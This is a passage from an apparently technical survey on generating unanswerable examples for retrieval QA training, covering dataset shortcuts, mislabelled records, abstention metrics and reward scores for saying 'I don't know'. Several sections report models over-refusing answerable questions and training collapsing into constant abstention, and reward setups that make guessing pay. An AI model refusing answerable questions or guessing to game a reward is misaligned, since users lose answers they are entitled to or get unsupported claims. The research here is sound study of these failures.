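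When Kirouane and Petrocheilos put real queries in the prompt as examples, the gain from reranking over BM25 rose from 0.040 to 0.081 on a ranking score from 0 to 1. A reranker is a slower model that reorders the first search results. They say they measured this on real queries, but the 0.081 looks more like a result for generated questions, because they also report a gain of 0.080 on generated test questions and only about 0.04 on real ones. The 0.04 comes from an internal observation, and they don't publish the number of queries behind it.

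They attribute the gap to the generator reusing the passage's vocabulary, which makes the questions easier than real ones. If they are right, restyling did not remove the overlap in their data either. Restyling is still worth doing because it fixes length and form with little effort, but it needs a separate instruction to use different words from the passage.

### Filtering by overlap or by name

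Abdalla, Abdallah and colleagues (2026) include such an instruction in *OBLIQ-IR*. They wanted a search model that finds documents by a hidden property, such as an author's style or the strategy behind a proof. The generator first writes a short description of that property. It then writes a query from the document and the description, with instructions to avoid rare words from the document and named people, places and things.

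They also measured whether the model had followed its instructions. Between 1.7% and 6.4% of the queries still contained a name from the source. On three of the four tasks, the wording overlap was about the same as for the target benchmark's queries, but on the fourth it was still too high. Comparing the overlap with that of real or benchmark queries is better than aiming for zero, since real users often repeat some of a document's words.

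Banning names works here because the queries look for any document with a certain property. Most factual questions need the name to make sense without the passage, so the ban would ruin them. For factual data, the generator should keep the name and reword the rest of the question, and the overlap filter should ignore names when measuring overlap, as Bandel and colleagues do.

Rewording high-overlap questions is also safer than deleting them all. Low-overlap questions include good paraphrases but also questions unrelated to their passage, so deleting the high-overlap ones raises the share of bad records. However, rewording can change what a question asks. If "How many passengers does the Halvik ferry carry?" became "How big is the boat to Halvik?", the target 140 would no longer clearly answer it. The developer therefore has to check again that the passage answers the new question and supports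 the target.

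## How unanswerable examples are made

An ordinary pipeline produces almost no unanswerable questions, because the generator writes each question from a passage that normally answers it. Running the question through a search component afterwards doesn't help. When Langlais and colleagues did this for the Pleias data, BM25 usually found the excerpt that the question had come from. In real use, by contrast, about half of the Warsaw students' questions had no single static source. A student model trained only on the pipeline's output would get almost no examples in which abstaining is right.

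Hiding the text from the question writer produces some unanswerable questions, but not many. *Know What You Don't Know* (Rajpurkar, Jia and Liang, 2018) describes an earlier dataset, NewsQA, whose question writers saw only a summary of each news article. 9.5% of the questions were unanswerable from the full article, and some of those labels were wrong.

Early evidence suggested that generating more unanswerable questions was worthwhile. *When in Doubt, Ask* (Nikolenko and Rezazadeh Kalehbasti, 2020) added generated questions to a well-known human-written dataset. Adding answerable questions raised the model's F1 score by 1.3%, adding unanswerable ones raised it by 5.0%, and adding both raised it by 6.7%. The gains presumably depend on how many unanswerable questions the test contains.

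### Six methods and their shortcuts

Developers make unanswerable examples in six main ways. Each can leave a clue, called a shortcut, that lets a student predict the label without comparing the question with the passages. A student that relies on a shortcut will do well in training and fail when the clue is missing. The table applies each method to the ferry passages. The target answer is always "I don't know."

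| Method | Ferry example | What the student could learn instead |
|---|---|---|
| Delete the passages | The Halvik passenger question, with no passages | Abstain when the prompt contains no passages |
| Swap in an unrelated question | "Who painted the Sistine Chapel ceiling?", with all three passages | Abstain when the topics differ |
| Remove the gold passage, keep hard negatives | The Halvik passenger question, with only [2] and [3] | Abstain when no passage repeats most of the question's words |
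| Delete or alter the answering words | The same question, with [1] cut to "The Halvik ferry began service in 1987." | Abstain when a passage is short or looks edited |
| Have people write near-miss questions | "How many crew members does the Halvik ferry carry?" | Abstain on words that the writers favoured, such as "never" |
| Have a model write out-of-scope questions | "Why did the Halvik ferry's owner choose Brenna Shipyard?" | Abstain when the question contains a name that the passages don't |

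Deleting an example's passages makes it unanswerable and takes one line of code. This prepares the student model for searches that return nothing, but not for the much more common searches that return related text without the answer.

Langlais and colleagues made the 5% of Pleias examples that teach abstention by replacing the original question with an unrelated one. They expected a system open to the public to receive many questions that its documents don't cover, and the method is reasonable for that purpose. The question and the passages also look normal on their own. But the student model only has to detect that a question about a chapel doesn't belong with passages about ferries. It could learn to do this perfectly and still answer "210" to the Halvik question when only the Torsund passage gives a passenger number.

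Swapping questions between records can fail when the questions aren't self-contained. For example, "When did it begin service?" might be moved from a record about a tram to one about the Halvik ferry, where passage [1] appears to answer it, but the target would still be "I don't know."

Removing the gold passage gives a harder example because the remaining passages are closely related to the question. Kirouane and Petrocheilos built about 20% of their Greek examples this way, using only hard negatives. In the ferry version, the student must not answer with either the Torsund ferry's 210 passengers or the Halvik ferry's 22 minutes.

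If most answerable questions repeat the wording of their gold passages, the student can learn the shortcut of abstaining whenever no passage closely matches the question. It would then abstain on "How many people fit on the boat to Halvik?" even with [1] in the prompt, because the question and the passage share only one content word. Abstaining when the passages are sufficient is called over-refusal. Rewording some of the answerable questions therefore also improves the unanswerable examples.

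The number of passages can also be a clue to whether a record is answerable. The answerable Greek records have three to six passages. If a developer removed the gold passage from such records without replacing it, every record with two passages would be unanswerable and every record with six would be answerable. Replacing the gold passage with another distractor avoids this.

The Greek dataset's unanswerable examples also include questions that its generator couldn't answer from the gold passage, so the accuracy of those labels depends on the generator. A weak generator fails mostly on difficult questions, so the student would learn to abstain on questions that are difficult but answerable.

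Deleting only the answering words leaves the rest of the passage unchanged. The developer gets a matched pair, with one version that answers the question and another that doesn't, so a model can no longer learn to predict the label from topic or vocabulary. It could still learn to predict the label from the edit, because every unanswerable passage will be a little shorter than its partner and a clumsy cut may leave an unnatural sentence. The developer can weaken these clues by also deleting irrelevant words from passages in answerable records.

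Altering the answer takes more care than deleting it, because the altered passage may still answer the question. Changing 140 to 160 in [1] only makes the passage support a different answer, as in Setiawan's doctored passages. To make the question unanswerable, the change has to remove the information or make it contradictory or ambiguous.

### Near-miss questions written by people

Rajpurkar and colleagues created SQuAD 2.0 by having crowdworkers write 53,775 unanswerable questions about the paragraphs of the original SQuAD. Each question had to be relevant to its paragraph, because otherwise a model could detect unanswerable questions by counting shared words. The paragraph also had to contain a plausible answer of the type the question asked for. Without this requirement, a model could abstain on any "how many" question whose paragraph contained no number.

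Crowdworkers could write up to five unanswerable questions for each paragraph. They saw the paragraph's existing answerable questions, which encouraged them to write similar ones. For example, one paragraph about conservation laws says that the later laws met little opposition. A worker asked "Which laws faced significant opposition?", for which "later laws" is a plausible but wrong answer. About half of the wrong answers that models gave to unanswerable questions were exactly the plausible answers the workers had in mind.

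Rajpurkar and colleagues sorted a sample of 100 of these questions by hand:

| What makes the question unanswerable | Share |
|---|---|
| No answer implied, for other reasons | 24% |
| A swapped name, number or date | 21% |
| An antonym | 20% |
| A phrase incompatible with what the paragraph says | 15% |
| A negation added or removed | 9% |
| A condition that nothing in the paragraph meets | 4% |
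| Nothing: the paragraph does answer it | 7% |

They then compared the human-written questions with two kinds made automatically. The first kind paired an existing question with another paragraph from the same article, chosen by word overlap. The second kind used rules to change an existing question, replacing names and numbers with similar ones, and nouns and adjectives with antonyms. They trained and tested three models on each kind separately. The best F1 score was 89.6 on the rule-made questions, 83.0 on the questions with retrieved paragraphs, and 67.6 on the human-written questions. The other two models also did worst on the human-written questions.

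These models are from 2018, so their scores have only historical interest, but the order is still informative. The rule-made questions were usually relevant because they kept the original paragraph, yet they were the easiest of all, so relevance is not enough to make a question hard. Rajpurkar and colleagues point out that the rules produced little variety, which would have made the pattern easy to learn. Each model was tested on the kind of question it had trained on, so the comparison measures how easy each kind is to detect, not how well a student trained on easy examples copes with hard ones.

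Paying people also limits the size of the dataset. At $10.50 an hour and seven minutes per paragraph, each question cost about 25 cents if the worker wrote all five questions for the paragraph.

### Out-of-scope questions written by a model

*ELOQ* (Peng, Evfimievski and colleagues, 2025) automated the writing of near-miss questions. GPT-4o-mini produced about 19,000 questions from 2,000 news articles, and roughly half of the questions were unanswerable. This cost about $80 in total, or less than half a cent per question.

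Simply asking a model for an unanswerable question tends to give dull results, so the method has the model make things up and then asks about the inventions. It works as follows:

1. The model lists the main claims in the article.
2. A script hides a third of the claims, and the model guesses what they were from the remaining ones, without seeing the article. This repeats for the other two thirds, and the whole cycle runs about three times, so the guesses drift away from the original.
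3. The model removes any guess that the article supports.
4. It writes one question about each guess that is left.
5. A final filter is meant to remove any question that the article answers.

For the Halvik ferry, the script might hide the claim about the 2019 conversion. The model could then guess that Brenna Shipyard, an invented company, refitted the ferry in 2015, and write the question in the table above.

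The unanswerable questions are relevant to their source articles. Five search methods each ranked the source article first out of 2,000 for between 46% and 56% of these questions. The labels are also fairly accurate. People checked 216 answerable and unanswerable questions and agreed with the intended label for 94.91% of them. Peng and colleagues also matched the two kinds of question in length, at an average of 16 words.

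However, the final filter seems to introduce a shortcut. Its published prompt checks whether the question mentions people, places, organisations or other entities that are absent from the article, not whether the article answers the question. The prompt for answerable questions forbids such mentions, so a student could learn to spot unanswerable questions by looking for an unfamiliar name. The filter may also discard some of the best examples, such as "How much did the Halvik ferry's battery conversion cost?", which mentions only things that appear in the passages.

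Peng and colleagues trained small classifiers to detect unanswerable questions from a language model's internal states. The classifier built on the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 was about as accurate as prompting the much larger Llama 3.1 70B. But the test questions came from the same pipeline, so unfamiliar names could have helped the classifier there too.

A question based on an invented claim can also have a false premise. "Why did the owner choose Brenna Shipyard?" assumes that the owner chose the shipyard, which may never have happened, so the question may need a different target answer from "I don't know".

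### Keeping or removing the passages

The table of shortcuts is based mostly on reasoning about what a student could learn. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested one case directly in *Training Negatives Still Matter After Calibrating Answerability Readouts*. They made two training sets with the same questions, labels and answerable examples. The unanswerable examples, taken from SQuAD 2.0, kept their original passages in one set and had a blank passage field in the other.

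They ran Qwen2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B on each prompt in these sets and recorded the model's hidden state, the list of numbers it computes internally, just before it would start to answer. They then trained a simple classifier, logistic regression, to predict from those numbers whether the passage answered the question, leaving the language models' weights unchanged.

The main measure is AUROC, the probability that the classifier gives a randomly chosen answerable example a higher score than a randomly chosen unanswerable one. Random guessing would give 0.5. Zhang and colleagues also had the language model answer all 11,873 questions in SQuAD 2.0's development set, then used each classifier to decide which answers to replace with an abstention. All tests used the original passages.

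| | Qwen, passages removed | Qwen, passages kept | Gemma, passages removed | Gemma, passages kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC on new articles | 0.923 | 0.947 | 0.904 | 0.934 |
| F1 after the veto | 78.71 | 82.70 | 76.92 | 78.85 |
| Exactly correct answers vetoed | 1,060 | 558 | 587 | 157 |
| Answers to unanswerable questions vetoed | 864 | 762 | 1,450 | 1,159 |

Keeping the passages improved both AUROC and F1, but it also let through more answers to unanswerable questions, 102 more for Qwen and 291 more for Gemma. F1 still rose because the number of correct answers let through increased by even more. Part of this trade-off comes from the veto's cutoff, which Zhang and colleagues chose to maximise F1. Someone who minds a wrong answer more than a missing one would choose a stricter cutoff.

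For Qwen, the classifier trained without passages did worse than no veto, which scored 81.51. Classifiers trained this way had an AUROC of at least 0.998 on unanswerable examples with blank passages, but 0.534 to 0.924 on examples with real passages, depending on the model and the layer that supplied the hidden state. A developer who tested only on examples made the same way as the training examples could therefore miss the failure.

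Keeping the passages isn't always better. With a simpler classifier that uses only the difference between average hidden states, removing them gave slightly better predictions for Gemma. Removing a passage also makes the prompt shorter, so the experiment can't show whether the classifiers learned to recognise irrelevant text or just stopped relying on length.

In a smaller test with fixed scenarios, Zhang and colleagues compared unanswerable training prompts that had no added sentence with ones that had an irrelevant sentence, matched in length to the evidence in the answerable prompts. After they adjusted the cutoffs, Qwen's accuracy was 89.8% without the added sentence and about 97% with it. Gemma's rose from 92.0% to about 94%, which could be due to chance. A classifier that used only individual words scored above 98.9% on the same test, so neither result shows that the models compared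 the question with the evidence.

This is indirect evidence about a fine-tuned student model, because fine-tuning changes the hidden states and the student has to produce an answer as well as judge the passages. I expect the student to have the same weakness, though the study doesn't measure it.

### Clues that belong to one dataset

Zhang and colleagues repeated the experiment on RepLiQA, a dataset of questions about fictional documents written by people. Keeping the passages helped again, but this means little because a much simpler classifier, given only the number of words in the question and in the passage, did better than the classifiers that used hidden states. Trained with the passages kept, it reached 95.3% accuracy, averaged over the answerable and unanswerable questions, compared with 91.6% and 86.8% for the hidden-state classifiers. Another classifier, given only the question,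 had an AUROC of 0.982.

So in RepLiQA, the label is largely predictable without reading the document. The fictional content prevents a model from answering from memory, but not from predicting the label. On SQuAD 2.0, the same kinds of text-only classifiers scored between 50.6% and 54.3%, hardly better than chance. The crowdworkers' effort to imitate answerable questions seems to have worked.

A model trained on such data may do worse on questions from other datasets. In *You Only Pass Once*, Luo, He and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen2.5 7B to judge whether a passage was sufficient to answer a question, using LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights. After training on RepLiQA, the model was right on 99.7% of RepLiQA's test questions but only 69.4% of SQuAD 2.0's. The same model scored 85.6% on SQuAD 2.0 when prompted without fine-tuning. Across four datasets, accuracy fell by an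 average of about 22 points when the test came from a different dataset than the training examples.

Luo and colleagues conclude that the trained model learns features of its source dataset. The RepLiQA result fits this well, because that dataset's labels are easy to guess. They contrast the trained model with a method that leaves the model's weights unchanged and scores its hidden state against a fixed direction, which lost only 2.3 points. The comparison slightly favors the fixed direction, which got a new cutoff for each dataset, set so that half of the questions counted as unanswerable, exactly the true share. The fine-tuned model got no such adjustment, so some of its 22-point loss may come from a badly placed cutoff rather than a failure to tell the questions apart.

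Luo and colleagues also found that edits can be detectable early in a model's processing. In one test, they replaced the two sentences a question depended on with unrelated text. By the 11th layer of a small Qwen model, the hidden states separated altered from intact examples with an AUROC of 0.905. They think this layer is too early to reflect whether the text is sufficient to answer the question, so the separation probably reflects the replacement itself.

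Developers can check for these clues before training a large model. A classifier given only the question should do no better than chance at predicting which records are unanswerable, and neither should one given only the passages or their lengths. The question-only check matters most when people or models wrote the unanswerable questions separately, and the passage-only check matters most after deletions and edits. Neither check can detect the topic mismatch left by a swapped question, but a score of word overlap between the question and the passages would.

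Mixing several methods should also help, since a clue that predicts the label on examples from one method fails on examples from the others. The sources don't test this directly.

### Altering questions and passages on a large scale

*RefusalBench* is the most systematic attempt to vary the defects. Muhamed and colleagues wrote 176 instructions for altering an answerable question or its passage, about ten for each combination of six kinds of insufficiency and three levels of severity. They designed the test to evaluate models, but the same instructions could produce training data.

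The lowest level of severity is the most interesting for that purpose, because the question remains answerable. In the ferry example, a mild contradiction might be an added sentence saying that the Halvik ferry carried 120 passengers until a refit in 1995. A careful reader would still answer 140. At the middle level, the passage might give two current capacities and no way to tell which is correct. Including both levels stops the student from learning to abstain whenever a passage has been altered. Muhamed and colleagues warn that a model trained on their instructions could overfit to the patterns they produce.

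Four models, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, made the alterations, and each then checked the results of all four. Contradictions, false premises and matters of opinion were easy to create, with approval rates above 95% on at least one of the two source datasets. Ambiguity and missing information were the hardest for every model. For these two types, approval rates were 75% to 85% for the better generators on the single-document questions, and below 55% for weaker ones on the multi-document questions.

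Missing information is hard to create because the generator must remove every trace of a fact while leaving a passage that still makes sense. The title, another sentence or an easy inference can still reveal the deleted fact. All of these models date from 2025 or earlier, so current generators probably do better, but the order of difficulty may well be the same.

On the single-document questions, models approved 91.0% of their own alterations on average, compared with 82.1% when a different model did the checking. This bias varied a lot between models, and Claude Sonnet 4 was stricter with itself, with approval rates of 75.7% for its own work and 97.3% across models. A developer who uses one model as both generator and judge therefore can't know in advance whether it will be more lenient or stricter with its own work.

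The judges also agreed poorly, with a Cohen's kappa as low as 0.061. Kappa ($\kappa$) measures how far two judges agree beyond what chance would produce:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of examples on which two judges agree, and $p_e$ is the share on which they would agree if their verdicts were unrelated. Suppose each judge approves 90% of examples. By chance, both would approve 81% and both would reject 1%, so $p_e$ is 0.82. If they agree on 83%, then $\kappa = (0.83 - 0.82)/(1 - 0.82) \approx 0.06$.

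So judges with a kappa of 0.061 can still agree on most examples. When most examples are good, two judges can agree on five out of six and still have almost no agreement about which ones are bad, and those are the ones a filter needs to remove. By comparison, the pairs of people who labelled Peng and colleagues' questions had kappas between 0.75 and 0.86.

Muhamed and colleagues dealt with this by keeping an alteration only if all four models approved it. If four judges each independently rejected 10% of examples, this strict rule would keep only 66%, and many of the discarded ones would be fine. Some bad examples still got through. An expert who reviewed 180 surviving examples from each dataset accepted 93.1% from one and 88.3% from the other. Ambiguous and incomplete examples fail the filter more often than other kinds, so a developer who wants enough of them has to generate extra or set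 a quota for each kind.

### When a remaining passage still answers the question

The most harmful error in this data is the false unanswerable, a record whose target is "I don't know" although one of its passages answers the question. For example, if a developer replaces passage [1] in the passenger question with the tourist brochure from the earlier example, the student would be trained to abstain even though the brochure also gives the capacity as 140.

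The same brochure would do less damage in an answerable record, because the target would still be 140 and only the citation would be incomplete. So false negatives are a more serious problem for abstention examples than for answerable ones.

Supposedly unanswerable records that contain an answer could be common if the developer doesn't check for them. Choi and colleagues found, using their model, that 16% of negatives were false, meaning they contained an answer. At that rate, a record with four negatives would have about a 50% chance of containing an answer if the false negatives were spread evenly. The real chance is probably lower, because false negatives cluster on popular questions and the usual guards remove some of them.

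Questions that aren't self-contained also produce the error. "How many passengers does the ferry carry?" doesn't specify which ferry, so after [1] is removed, the Torsund passage still provides an answer, 210.

Majmudar and Filatova (2026), in *Load-Bearing Context*, studied how often a single deletion removes necessary information. They used 53 puzzles from the United Kingdom Linguistics Olympiad, in which solvers work out the rules of an unfamiliar language from a few translated examples. For each example, they counted the questions that needed a word found in no other example, and they treated those questions as unanswerable if the example was deleted. In seven of the puzzles, no single deletion would have removed a necessary word.

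Even in the other 46, deleting a random example might remove nothing important. A developer can apply the same idea to passages by checking whether more than one contains the answer. In the original ferry records, only [1] gives the Halvik ferry's capacity, so removing it makes the question unanswerable. After the brochure is added, removing [1] alone is not enough, because the brochure also gives the capacity.

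Matching words is only a rough test. It would miss a brochure that gives the capacity as "seven score", and it can mark information as lost when a solver could still infer it from related words. Majmudar and Filatova found that three leading models often answered correctly after a supposedly essential example was removed, and rarely abstained. The models may have inferred the answer from the remaining examples or remembered the published puzzle. A correct answer therefore doesn't prove that the label was wrong, but it is a good reason to recheck the record.

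Measuring the error rate is difficult too. When Kirouane and Petrocheilos audited their abstention examples, a judge marked 20.4% of the labels as wrong. It also marked 23.5% as wrong in a control set from which they had definitely removed the gold passage. They concluded that most of the flags were the judge's mistakes and estimated the real error rate at about 5%.

The control is sensible, but it assumes that removing the gold passage always makes a question unanswerable. If some of the remaining hard negatives contained the answer, the judge correctly flagged those records, and the control set had the same fault as the training data. Reading a few dozen flagged records by hand would have shown how many were real errors.

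People also write questions that are labelled unanswerable but can be answered from the passage. In Rajpurkar and colleagues' sample, 7% of the supposedly unanswerable questions were answerable, even though careful, paid writers wrote each question from a single paragraph. People would probably miss more answers if they had to check ten passages instead of one.

The most direct safeguard is to test the finished record. After removing the gold passage and adding the last distractor, the developer gives a judge the question and all the remaining passages together, and asks whether they contain enough information for a definite answer. If the judge finds an answer, the developer can return the question to the answerable set, citing the passage that answers it, instead of discarding it. Kirouane and Petrocheilos used a similar check for their test set, requiring a second model to confirm that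 each question was answerable only from its source passage.

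## Teaching a model to say "I don't know"

A training example with an unanswerable question teaches the student model to abstain only if its target answer is an abstention. A developer can write that target directly, but it often comes from the generator, whose prompt tells it to say "I don't know" when the passages lack the answer. The prompt affects that one response without changing the generator's weights, whereas training on the target changes the student's weights, which the developer hopes will lead it to abstain on similar questions.

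### How an instruction becomes a target

The pipeline saves whatever the generator writes as training targets, including its mistakes. If the generator misses "carries 140 passengers" in the passage and abstains, that target trains the student to over-refuse, while a made-up price for the battery conversion trains it to make up prices.

A badly worded instruction can cause such mistakes. Katerenchuk and colleagues told the generator for their banking model, FinRAG-12B, to say "I don't know" if none of the sources were relevant. But a relevant passage may not contain the answer. Passage [2], for example, is relevant to the cost of the battery conversion, so a generator that followed the instruction literally would try to answer.

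The student's own prompt, in training and in use, contains nearly the same instruction. Yet its 17,795 abstention training examples pair questions with passages that are on topic but insufficient, so their targets contradict the instruction. The prompt also requires at least one citation in every answer, which "I don't know" can't satisfy. The student can probably learn the intended behavior from the targets, but it would be simpler to write "if the sources do not contain the answer" in the prompt.

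The phrase "I don't know" should also have only one meaning. In a simpler pipeline the same team built for comparison, the generator wrote the question and answer together and was told to reply "I don't know" if the sources didn't support a good question. A script could easily mistake that reply for an answer. The earlier example prompt avoids this by using a separate code, NONE.

### Four ways to abstain

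"I don't know" is the most common target, but there are alternatives:

| Form | Target for "How much did the battery conversion cost?" |
|---|---|
| Fixed string | I don't know. |
| Varied wording | "The passages don't say" in one record, "I can't tell from these sources" in another |
| Explanation | I don't know. The passages mention the conversion but not its cost. |
| Partial answer | The ferry switched to batteries in 2019 [2], but the passages don't give the cost. |

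A fixed refusal string is the easiest to produce, and a program can count it by exact match. Varied wording might stop the student model from tying abstention to one phrase, but evidence for this is lacking. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) describes training on 1,000 refusal examples with ten templates but doesn't compare this with using a single template.

When an "I don't know" answer includes a reason, the developer can check that reason. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) asked five reasoning models to say "I don't know" to unsolvable mathematics problems and explain why. The weakest model abstained on 16.9% of the problems and gave a correct reason on 14.4%, so about one abstention in seven came with a wrong reason or none. In *HopRefusalBench* (2026), which tests models that search for information, models identified the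 right problem in 84.7% to 98.4% of their refusals, depending on the model. A wrong reason in a training target is an unsupported claim. For example, "The passages don't mention a battery conversion" would be false, even though abstaining was right.

A partial answer is often the most useful to a reader, but it is harder to score. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) counts it as an abstention, along with caveats and statements about what the question leaves out, but a program that looks for "I don't know" would count the partial answer in the table as an ordinary answer.

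The same program would accept "I don't know, but probably about two million euros" as an abstention, although it contains a guess. *When Visual Evidence Is Insufficient* (2026), a study of questions about images, reports that further training could raise refusal to nearly 100%, but that some responses both refused and attempted an answer. A developer who allows partial answers therefore needs a judge to check that the passages support the part after "but".

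### Measuring abstention

Training that reduces unsupported answers tends to increase over-refusal, so a single number is rarely enough. The usual measures are:

- **Abstention rate:** the share of all questions on which the model abstains.
- **Precision of abstention:** the share of its abstentions that fall on unanswerable questions.
- **Recall of abstention:** the share of unanswerable questions on which it abstains.
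- **Over-refusal rate:** the share of answerable questions on which it abstains.
- **Accuracy on answered questions:** the share of its answers that are correct.

*Stick to What You Know* (2026) defines precision and recall in the same way. Suppose a test has 100 questions, 20 of them unanswerable, and two students each abstain 20 times:

| | Student A | Student B |
|---|---|---|
| Abstentions on unanswerable questions | 15 | 4 |
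| Abstentions on answerable questions | 5 | 16 |
| Abstention rate | 20% | 20% |
| Precision | 75% | 20% |
| Recall | 75% | 20% |
| Over-refusal rate | 6% | 20% |
| Correct answers out of 80 given | 70 (88%) | 60 (75%) |

Student B's abstention rate exactly matches the true share of unanswerable questions, but it does no better than a model that abstains at random, so the abstention rate alone is misleading. Recall alone is also misleading, because a model that always abstains has perfect recall.

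Instructions can produce this kind of indiscriminate caution. *Dr. No* (2026) reports that on one test with images, an instruction to abstain greatly improved results on unanswerable questions, but accuracy on answerable ones fell sharply. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, gave trivia questions to 12 versions of small open models and told them to abstain if their chance of being right was below 75%. Adding a line that limited the reply to an answer or "I abstain" raised the average abstention rate from 20% to 91%. When forced to answer, the same models were right on 35% to 61% of questions, so many of the abstentions must have replaced correct answers.

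Training that has nothing to do with abstention can cause the opposite error, in which a model answers when it should abstain. Kirichenko and colleagues tested 20 models on more than 35,000 unanswerable questions from 20 datasets, along with answerable ones. Fine-tuning for step-by-step reasoning reduced abstention by 24% on average. They also tested published checkpoints of Tülu 3, an open model, and found that supervised fine-tuning sharply reduced its abstention when the context lacked necessary details, perhaps because the training data contained few such cases. The Mistral models described earlier lost most of their abstentions under similar conditions. A developer who wants to preserve abstention therefore has to include examples of it in the training data, even if the starting model already abstains reasonably well.

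### How many abstention examples to use

Katerenchuk and colleagues tried proportions of unanswerable examples from 10% to 30%, in steps of two percentage points. They chose 22% as the best compromise between unsupported answers and over-refusal. Above 26%, the student left too many answerable questions unanswered. They don't publish scores for each proportion, so it isn't clear how much better 22% was than 20% or 24%.

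It also isn't clear what the 22% is a share of. The paper describes the 17,795 abstention examples as 22% of the training mixture, but they make up 18% of all 98,648 records. Their number is equal to 22% of the other 80,853 records. Making abstentions 22% of the total while keeping those other records would take about 22,800 abstention examples, or 5,000 more than the team used. Training had two stages, and all of the abstention examples were in the second, where they made up 46% of the records.

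Training order had a very large effect. The table shows results on 258 banking questions, some of them unanswerable. The "staged" version was trained in two stages, and the "mixed" version was trained on the same sources all at once. The counts were calculated from the published percentages.

| Model | Abstention rate | Abstentions | Correct abstentions | QA F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B, no extra training | 4.3% | 11 | not reported | 0.964 |
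| FinRAG-12B | 12.0% | 31 | not reported | 0.936 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20.2% | 52 | not reported | 0.900 |
| Staged version | 13.2% | 34 | 19 (56%) | 0.938 |
| Mixed version | 46.5% | 120 | 47 (39%) | 0.706 |

The staged and mixed versions abstained at very different rates even though they were trained on the same data, so a developer can't expect 22% to work equally well with another training schedule.

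Katerenchuk and colleagues conclude that the untrained Gemma model abstains too little, GPT-4.1 too much, and FinRAG-12B about the right amount. But they don't report how many of the 258 questions were unanswerable, so we can't tell from the abstention rates which model is well calibrated.

The mixed version correctly abstained 47 times, so at least 47 questions (18%) were unanswerable. GPT-4.1's 52 abstentions could therefore be almost exactly the right number, and the published results don't show that it over-refused. FinRAG-12B abstained 31 times, so it missed at least 16 unanswerable questions even if every abstention was correct. The staged version, which is probably a better guide to FinRAG-12B's precision, correctly abstained on 19 of at least 47 unanswerable questions, a recall of at most about 40%, and refused 15 answerable ones.

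The untrained model has the highest QA F1 of the three main models, but this score mostly measures how often a model answers. Katerenchuk and colleagues describe it as a combination of the share of answers that are correct and the share of answerable questions that receive an answer. It apparently leaves out the unanswerable questions. The untrained model abstained only 11 times, so it must have answered at least 36 unanswerable questions. If those answers had counted as errors, its F1 could not have exceeded 0.92. Across all seven models in the paper, F1 falls almost steadily as abstention rises. The untrained model's higher F1 is good evidence that training made FinRAG-12B answer fewer answerable questions, but it can't show whether the training was worthwhile.

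### Training by reward

Supervised fine-tuning needs a written target for every question. Reinforcement learning instead has the student write its own responses, scores them, and makes the higher-scoring ones more probable. The developer has to choose a score for abstaining, which determines how confident the student should be before it answers.

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning*, gave 1 for a correct short answer, 0.1 for abstaining and 0 for a wrong answer. (Badly formatted responses lost 0.2.) If the student's chance of being right is $p$, the expected score for answering is

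$$1\cdot p + 0\cdot(1-p) = p$$

Abstaining always earns 0.1, so answering pays whenever $p$ is above 10%. For any scores $r_c$ for a correct answer, $r_a$ for abstaining and $r_w$ for a wrong answer, answering pays when

$$p\,r_c + (1-p)\,r_w > r_a \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad p > \frac{r_a-r_w}{r_c-r_w}$$

| Correct | Abstain | Wrong | Answer if the chance of being right is above |
|---|---|---|---|
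| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| 1 | 0.1 | 0 | 10% |
| 1 | 0 | −1 | 50% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 50% |
| 1 | 0.5 | −1 | 75% |
| 1 | 0 | −3 | 75% |

With the scores in the first row, guessing can raise the model's score but never lower it. The third and fourth rows set the same threshold because it depends only on the relative sizes of the gaps between the scores. *TIAR* (2026) derives the 50% threshold for the third row, a common choice in this research. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) keeps 1 and −1 for right and wrong answers and treats the abstention score as adjustable.

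A threshold of 10% can be enough to discourage guessing when the passages lack the answer, because the student has almost no chance of guessing a detail such as the exact cost of the battery conversion. But a guess at a yes-or-no question, such as "Does the Halvik ferry carry cars?", is right about half the time, so this reward would teach the student to guess if the scorer took the correct answer from another document. Scoring every definite answer as wrong when the passages are insufficient removes that incentive, but it makes the reward depend on accurate labels, as supervised training does.

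Wang and colleagues trained two small models on trivia questions, mathematics problems (a quarter of them unanswerable) and longer questions. On TriviaQA, Qwen3-4B's wrong answers fell from 65.9% to 28.9%, and its correct answers rose from 33.7% to 45.4%. The other model's early improvement came almost entirely from fewer wrong answers, and correct answers became much more common only later, so learning to abstain is evidently easier than learning to answer correctly.

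On two sets of unanswerable questions, Qwen3-4B's scores rose from 53.9% to 96.5% on one and from 5.5% to 74.2% on the other. These tests left out the answerable questions, so they measure how often the model abstains when it should, but not how often it refuses questions it could answer.

### Why the right reward may still fail

The threshold formula describes the best policy, but training may not find it, and the student's chance of being right changes during training. In *Honesty Is a Race* (2026), a small Qwen model was trained on school mathematics, scoring 1 for a correct answer, 0 for abstaining and a penalty for an error. Under one penalty, answering had a higher expected score than abstaining only if the model was more than 75% accurate. The model kept answering because its accuracy passed that level within 40 steps. A much larger penalty raised the threshold to 90%, which the model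 didn't reach (its accuracy was 80% in one run and 77% in another).

Training can also get stuck on abstention. Many methods train the student on differences in score between several responses to the same question. Once all of those responses are abstentions, they earn the same score, and training no longer pushes the student back toward answering. *KARL* (2026) reports such a collapse with scores of 1, 0 and −1. *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (Arora, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports it in a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model with an abstention score of 0.4, and in a maze-solving program and a Minesweeper player. With an abstention score of 0.1, the maze-solving program did the opposite and stopped using its safe option.

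Their method, GracefulRL, keeps scores of 1 for a correct answer, $c$ for abstaining and 0 for an error, but changes what training maximises. With $p_S$ for the probability of a correct answer and $p_E$ for the probability of an error, the objective is

$$J=(1-c)\log p_S + c\log(1-p_E)$$

The logarithm of a probability drops steeply near zero. Training therefore strongly pushes a student that almost never answers correctly to do so more often, even if it currently abstains nearly every time.

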